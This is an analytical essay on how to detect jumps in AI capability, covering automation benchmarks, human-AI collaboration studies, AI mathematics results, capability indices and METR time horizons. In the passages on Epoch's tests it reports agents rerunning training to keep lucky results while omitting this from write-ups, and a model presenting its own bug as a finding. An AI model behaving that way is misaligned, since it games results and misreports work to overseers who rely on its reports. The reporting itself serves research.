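A delay in releasing a model makes it look like a leap over the last public one, even if both lie on the trend. A change in the delay can also move a model off the trend. Suppose companies usually wait nine months to release a model, and one company releases its model immediately. If the trend is 13.6 points a year, that model will score about ten points above it, although capability has not jumped. Dating models by when training finished would correct this, where companies disclose that date. A delay can also hide a real jump until the company releases the model.

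### Six indicators

The table lists observations that could reveal a jump and gives the expected result for each if AI mainly assists people, if it steadily takes over more tasks, and if its capability jumps.

| Indicator | Gradual augmentation | Steady automation | Jump | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump across unrelated tests | New models land near the old line | New models land near the old line | One model lands far above the line on tests with little in common | A larger computing budget |
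| Sustained slope change | The yearly gain stays about the same | The yearly gain stays the same or creeps up | Successive models pull further and further away from the old line | Someone picks the starting date after seeing the data |
| Human involvement no longer improves results | A person with AI does better than AI alone | The person's contribution shrinks, one kind of task at a time | It disappears for many kinds of task within one generation of models | People accept the output without checking it |
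| Output grows with computing power while staff is constant | Staff time limits output | The limit rises as each item needs less staff time | Twice the computing power gives about twice the useful output | Output that nobody uses |
| Work no one could do before | People do familiar work faster or better | AI does familiar work more cheaply | AI solves problems in several fields on which experts had made serious attempts | Problems that few people had tried |
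| Faster AI research that computing power does not explain | Researchers save time on some tasks, and progress speeds up a little | Progress speeds up step by step | Progress speeds up abruptly and stays fast | Unreported growth in computing power, data or staff |

Capability tests can't distinguish augmentation from automation, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether anyone later works alongside it. Indicators that involve people can make that distinction, but two of them may also change abruptly without a jump in capability. Demirer and colleagues showed that a small improvement can be enough to make a firm hand over a whole chain of tasks to AI. A sudden change in how people work is therefore stronger evidence of a jump in capability if test scores have jumped too.

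#### Does a person still help?

To distinguish a jump from gradual gains, researchers need to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of tasks alone and 75% with a person's help. Its successor solves 80% alone and 85% with help, and the next solves 92% alone and 90% with help. The person's contribution falls from 15 percentage points to five and then to minus two, which is what steady automation looks like. If it fell from 15 to minus two in one step, in law, engineering and accounting at once, a jump would be the better explanation.

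By this standard, AI already needed no help in early 2023 with the short business texts in Noy and Zhang's study, but that did not show a jump in its ability to run a marketing department. It is more useful to track how many kinds of work AI becomes able to do without help in a given period, and how long those tasks are.

The choice of participants can also distort the comparison. The consultants who repeated GPT-4's mistakes in 2023 added little, but a more careful person could have corrected those mistakes. Researchers should therefore recruit people who know the subject and give them time and a reason to check the model's answers.

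#### Does more computing power mean more output?

A firm could test this without waiting for a new model by doubling its computing power and keeping the same staff. If the ten analysts in the earlier example still produce 400 reports a week, their attention is the limit, but if they produce 800 equally good ones, their attention is no longer the limit.

Comparing one year with the next is less reliable, because staff may be learning to check reports faster. The firm also has to count only the reports that someone uses. When GitHub developers adopted agents, their lines of code grew far more than their releases did, so counting lines would have made it look as if people hardly limited output any more.

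A change in this indicator can be abrupt even if the model improves smoothly. AI Impacts discusses a related argument that a system can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than a person at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might already be much better than any driver at noticing cyclists. AI Impacts doubts that this often causes large jumps, because people can usually benefit from a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. But some strengths, such as speed, are hard to benefit from while a person supervises. If a system works a hundred times as fast as its supervisor, most of that speed is wasted until she stops checking every step.

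#### Is the work really new?

AI Impacts leaves first examples out of its count of historic breakthroughs, because any first example is an infinite improvement on zero and the count would otherwise include every new brand of scooter. It looks instead for a change in a broader measure that people already cared about. For example, the number of long-standing problems that mathematicians and their tools solve in a year is a better measure than the number of AI proofs of a particular theorem, which goes from zero to one with the first proof.

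Cheaper attempts can also produce a burst of new results. A model with a 1% chance of solving each open problem will solve about ten out of a thousand independent ones. If the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth and the budget stays the same, the model can try ten thousand and solve about a hundred. The results are real, and some may be important, but the model's ability has not changed. To tell whether a burst comes from greater ability or more attempts, one needs to know how many problems the model tried and how hard specialists had worked on them before.

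#### Has AI research itself sped up?

Christiano proposed measuring how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, and later to a ninth each year, developers are then making two years of progress in one. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. His doubt has some force, because using less computing power to do what models can already do may not bring anyone closer to a new ability. The measure is more informative if it includes each new level of performance as models reach it.

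Researchers also have to account for the computing power used for experiments. A company that runs twice as many experiments will probably find improvements sooner, even if AI contributes nothing. The same goes for hiring more researchers or buying better data. Only the improvement that remains after subtracting these effects can count as a gain from AI, and outsiders rarely have the figures to calculate it.

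Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views both allow for a great acceleration in AI research, but they differ over the intermediate stages. If research runs at 1.5 times its old speed for a while, then at twice and then at three times, and customers are buying the AI tools that speed it up, Christiano's account looks better. If research goes from barely faster to ten times as fast within weeks, Yudkowsky's account looks better.

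The indicators also differ in how soon they could show a change. Testers can compare a new model with the old trend within days of getting access to it, while a 50% increase in the yearly gain might take 18 months to detect. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together take months to run, and by then a newer model may be available. A company can see changes in its own research and output much sooner than the public can. If it keeps its best model for internal use, its research could speed up sharply while its public models stay on the old trend.

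## Tests of AI doing whole pieces of work alone

In a productivity trial, a person can fix the AI's mistakes or discard its work, so the result reflects how well the two perform together. Other researchers give an AI agent a whole assignment to complete without human help, then judge the finished work as a client or employer would. If the work passes, the agent has automated that assignment.

Such tests can understate or overstate how much of a job AI can do. If an agent does nine tenths of a project well and spoils the rest, the project counts as a failure, although a firm could save a lot of labour by having a person finish it. But the agent starts with a brief and files that someone else has prepared, and in an ordinary job that preparation can be much of the work.

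### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of over 25 hours per project.

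Human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated if they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to mid-2026, which correspond to these numbers of projects:

| Agent | Automated projects, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | 6 | 2.5% |
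| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The sixfold rise took less than a year, but part of it comes from a better harness. The three newest models had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review or the budget ran out. Opus 4.6 ran in a different harness. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is fairer because they had the same set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, as it costs more to run.

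The average project was worth $600. A client who tried Fable 5 first, and hired a professional whenever it failed, would spend up to $150 on the AI plus an average of 84% of $600 on the professional, or about $655 per project. With Opus 4.8 the total is $600, the same as hiring the professional from the start. The agents often spent less than the limit, but the client would also have to check every result. At these success rates, automation saves money mainly for clients who can tell in advance which projects suit the AI.

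An AI's work can be hard to check. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. So at most about a third of the projects it accepted met the human standard. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether a particular project is acceptable.

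### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

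GPT-5.2 automated only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Index and GDPval both measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so most of the difference in results must come from the assignments. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, with the necessary background supplied. Many of the Index's freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software and to notice when the result looks wrong. Neither test's percentage measures the share of the economy that GPT-5.2 could automate.

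Newer tests add longer office assignments. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%. Mercor built the tasks with its own network of experts and publishes the ranking itself. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test where agents handle changing duties for a simulated nine-hour day while following the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Pass-or-fail scoring may exaggerate the gap between models.

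Large parts of the economy have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 benchmarks that together cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the US government's occupational database. They cover tasks in 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practice occupations.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

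A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. The unmet criteria may also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too short for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would draw a false conclusion about the models, even if the rest of the experiment was done well.

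In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met Epoch's standard for a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

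The zero is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. By October it had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, no model will ever pass many of the remaining ones, even as AI takes over more of the organisation's work. It would be useful to report the number of retired tasks alongside the scores.

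### Two tests of research

Research is a demanding case because the agent has to decide what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so no model could have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

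Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way to further train a language model. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had no internet access and 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

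SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. The agents also struggled to carry it out and to interpret experiments that went badly.

Both tests set a high bar. Epoch compared the agents' work with a method that had already succeeded, and most researchers' ideas don't. Nobody gave a typical human researcher the same question and budget, so we know that the agents fell short of good published research but not how they compare with an ordinary member of a research team. One study covered only two questions and the other only one invention, so a single lucky agent could have changed the results.

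METR has found a similar weakness in smaller pieces of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

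### Mathematics in late 2026

The record in mathematics looks different. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had described AI as good at searching through a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". At that point, AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made at least some progress on about 9% of them.

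Then came problems that specialists had worked on for decades:

- In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most inputs. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day.
- Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the time needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Decades of human work had brought the best known exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).
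- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument.

### What checkable answers contribute

Unlike a research plan or an advertisement, a proof can be checked step by step. A program such as Lean can do the checking if someone writes the proof in its formal language. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code for this purpose, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

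This helps first in training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's report names coding and mathematics as the areas where reinforcement learning has driven progress. Choosing a research direction is harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

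A reliable checker also helps when people use the model. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. With a perfect checker, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of finding at least one correct answer. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in ten, then out of 1,000 attempts it passes 10 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and a person has to go through all 109. A better model or more computing power then helps much less.

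Having a number to optimise isn't enough, however. Epoch's agents could measure the effect of each training method, but the measurements were slow, expensive and noisy, and repeating a run could make a useless method look good. Proofs don't have that last problem, because a false proof stays false however many times it is submitted. The work also needs a check that is inexpensive and hard to pass with bad work, and much of office work lacks a check that meets both conditions.

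Even with a formal check, a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question. People had also chosen all these famous problems long before, while the agents in the research tests had to do more of the choosing themselves.

### A jump in one kind of work?

AI has solved problems that experts had seriously attempted in several fields of mathematics, which is one of the better tests for a jump in capability. More attempts can't easily explain these results, because OpenAI's model mostly had one prompt per problem, although a single prompt can set off a long internal search. AI also moved very quickly from the easiest unsolved problems to the invariant subspace problem.

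Several of these proofs came from unreleased models, while the tests of office work and research used public ones, which could explain some of the contrast, but not all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers. The same model averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and completed none of them acceptably. It also didn't lead in every subject with checkable answers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

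GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, has also contributed new theory. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas, which came from the model, were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

AI has probably made a jump in proving theorems that has not carried over to work that a person has to judge. Progress on freelance projects has also been fast, but nobody has published scores on them for the models of late 2026. We also can't tell yet whether progress in mathematics will continue at this pace or return to its earlier pace from a higher level.

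### When a person makes the result worse

Khanna and his colleagues added something to what the AI produced. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together can show whether people usually add something.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

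In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

Suppose a person reviewing the AI's answers corrects 40% of its errors but also overturns 10% of its correct answers.

| AI alone, correct out of 100 | Errors the person fixes | Correct answers the person spoils | Together |
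|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. If the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, review raises accuracy only while the AI's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is 80% here.

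Most of the pooled experiments involved choosing between given options, often with older kinds of AI, so the averages are weak evidence about an agent that spends a day on a project. Later experiments with chatbots have found the same problem, though. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference materials 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it often didn't use the better answers available to them.

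A person can also make an AI's answer worse by leaving out information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. When the chatbots received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Many left out important details or failed to pick up the right suggestion. Real patients don't come with a complete written description, so the 94.9% figure overstates how well the chatbots would do without someone to ask the right questions.

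AI can therefore augment a worker by the usual measure, because she does better with it than without it, even when her employer would get better results from the AI alone. Firms may still have reason to keep people in some work where AI is ahead on average. Suppose the AI in the last row marked 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and those 20 included 8 of its 10 errors. If the same reviewer checked only those 20, she would fix about three errors and spoil about one correct answer, for a total of 92 correct answers instead of 85.

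People also add most when they know something the AI doesn't or can see a mistake it overlooks, as Epoch's staff did with the failed runs. They may lose this advantage if the remaining errors become harder to spot or reviewers get out of practice. If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, their help starts to do harm once the AI is more than 67% accurate, rather than 80%.

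## Whether capability scores show a jump

Tests of whole assignments, such as the Remote Labor Index, are too new to have the long trend needed to detect a jump. Individual older benchmarks are not much better, because models often go from failing one to scoring nearly full marks within a year or two, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. Researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks into one capability index or by measuring tasks by how long they take people.

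### How an index puts different tests on one scale

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two: its difficulty *D*, and a slope α (alpha) that describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out near 0% and 100%, links them:

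**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model B scores 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts A's capability 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. B's 50% puts its capability level with the difficulty of the hard benchmark, 10 points above A's. Comparing only A's 73% with B's 50% would make A look better because the scores come from different benchmarks.

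| | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 150 | 88% (predicted) | 50% |

B never took the easy benchmark, but the index can predict its score. The link depends on A having taken both.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an arbitrary 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It then finds the values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope that best fit all the scores together. The fit doesn't use release dates, so if capability turns out to rise in a straight line over time, the method hasn't assumed that result.

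The index's main weakness is that one number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding coding benchmarks to the index would therefore move Claude up. Epoch AI also warns that tuning a model to particular benchmarks can inflate its place on the index.

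The index also becomes less precise when models score near the maximum on its benchmarks. On the easy benchmark in the example, a model at 155 should score 92% and one at 160 should score 95%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference.

### Fitting a line and looking for a bend

Researchers find the trend by plotting the best models' scores against their release dates and fitting a straight line. To look for a change in slope, they fit two lines that meet at a break and compare their slopes. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend where the points stray from a single line, so some bends will appear by chance.

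Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated years of benchmark scores. When they doubled the rate of progress from a certain date, the method usually detected the change within two to three months, provided that all models sped up and the scores were not too noisy. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one. Suppose a real doubling occurs in 20 of 100 cases and the method detects them all. It would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only about two in five alarms would be correct.

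In the real scores, the method found a break in April 2024. The best models' scores rose by 0.35 units a year on the original scale before the break and by 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the twofold change Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold. The break came a few months before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. New training methods are a plausible cause, but the statistics can't show what caused the break.

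### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time instead of on an abstract scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

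The 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long. For a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, that implies a curve like this:

| Time a person needs | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model succeeds | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 23% |

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an agent can work before it fails. An agent's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task at its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

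An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project might have needed far less time. METR's tasks are defined in advance, like those in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, and a program scores the results.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the trends on its original 170 tasks and on a revised set of 228. The last column gives the newer figures as growth per year.

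| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but about every four months from 2023. The doubling time since 2024 is shorter still, but it is based on fewer models. Part of the faster growth comes from revising the set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper even though the models are the same.

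The growth rate is nevertheless more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error shifts all the horizons together, so the growth rate hardly changes. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

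Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Tasks that take people from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 reflects a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. But when they estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, the result nearly matched METR's published curve. The curve therefore tracks the growth in ability on these tasks well, even where a model's horizon in minutes is wrong.

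Time horizons and the capability index both suggest that progress sped up around 2024. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold acceleration, close to the 1.95-fold change that Ho and colleagues found. However, the two measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on problems that a computer can mark, so their agreement adds only limited support. If the new training methods mainly helped with such problems, both measures would show an acceleration even if other abilities had not improved as fast.

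### Running out of hard tasks

A model's time horizon can be measured only if the model fails enough tasks. METR's revised set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest.

If all 31 tasks took a person 16 hours, then by the curve in the example above, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed at half of them, or about 15, and a model with a 32-hour horizon at 64%, or about 20. Doubling the horizon would therefore add four or five successes, while luck alone typically shifts the count by about three. Running each task again hardly helps, because an AI's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

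The problem became serious in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a month earlier that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours. If both central estimates were right, the horizon had doubled in about two months. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, which overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

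In May, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published no horizon for several later models, so the public series stopped when it would have been most useful.

METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on the new set, but models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement.

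Longer tasks can test more capable models, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Having four people attempt a 100-hour task takes 400 hours, and some of the four may fail. The more METR relies on estimated times instead, the less certain it is that a "100-hour task" takes 100 hours. Open-ended tasks also often need a person to judge the result, which makes scoring slower and less consistent. Nguyen and Fithian add that the link between human time and difficulty for AI may not hold for longer tasks. There could be another range where tasks get longer but hardly any harder, and a model that reached it would appear to jump in capability.

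### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. It is the best candidate for a jump in the public scores, but it looks different on the two measures.

METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is not obviously a jump, because a trend that started at 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and doubled every 131 days would have reached about 17 hours by the day of the announcement.

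Anthropic's own version of the capability index shows a clearer break. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report on a new model), this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The line Anthropic fitted to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

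Both results can be right. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly doubling the time horizon. If Anthropic's points are about the same size, a model 5.8 points above the trend should have a horizon of about 37 hours, not 17. METR's interval includes both values, so its measurement can't show whether there was a jump.

Anthropic also looked for a change in slope by fitting two lines, with the break at one of three earlier models. The later line was between 1.9 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. That sounds like a large acceleration, but a single step can produce the same ratios. If one model is five months ahead of schedule and the break is two months before it, the later line has to cover seven months of normal progress in two, which makes it 3.5 times as steep. In general:

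**slope ratio = 1 + (size of the step in months / months since the break)**

| Break at | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio from a single 5.8-point step | Ratio Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The calculation assumes that the earlier models lay exactly on the old line, which explains some of the differences, but it is close enough to show that these ratios are not evidence of lasting acceleration. If every later model kept to the old rate, the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 would drop to about 1.4 after another year.

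Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual scatter. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not move the frontier, and nine days is too short to learn what comes after a jump. Its score therefore can't show whether progress had returned to normal. It is more useful as a clue to the cause of the jump, because whatever lifted Mythos Preview above the line had not lifted Opus 4.7.

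A larger model would fit this pattern well. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus. If size made the difference, we would expect an Opus model released in the same month to stay on the Opus trend, and it did. The gain would then be a single step, like other gains from a larger computing budget. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers but gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from size and how much from better methods.

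Tuning to the tests is harder to rule out than with an independent index, because Anthropic both built most of the benchmarks and trained the model. But Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 with the same index, so tuning explains the gap only if Anthropic tuned Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.7. Measurement error may be a bigger concern. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain than those of earlier models, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

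**A lasting acceleration** would also have put Mythos Preview above the line, and Opus 4.7 came too soon to rule it out. If AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, the effect should have appeared in the models the company developed with Mythos Preview's help, which came later in the year.

A larger model is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for both April models without further assumptions, but the only evidence for it is a leak and two data points.

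### A steep rise on one benchmark

The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

How sudden a rise looks depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI:

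| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an index value of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If models gain 15 points a year, they need more than two years to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about ten months on ARC-AGI. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden jump on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this happens when a test's questions are all about equally hard, because the score then responds strongly to changes in capability near that level of difficulty and hardly at all to changes elsewhere.

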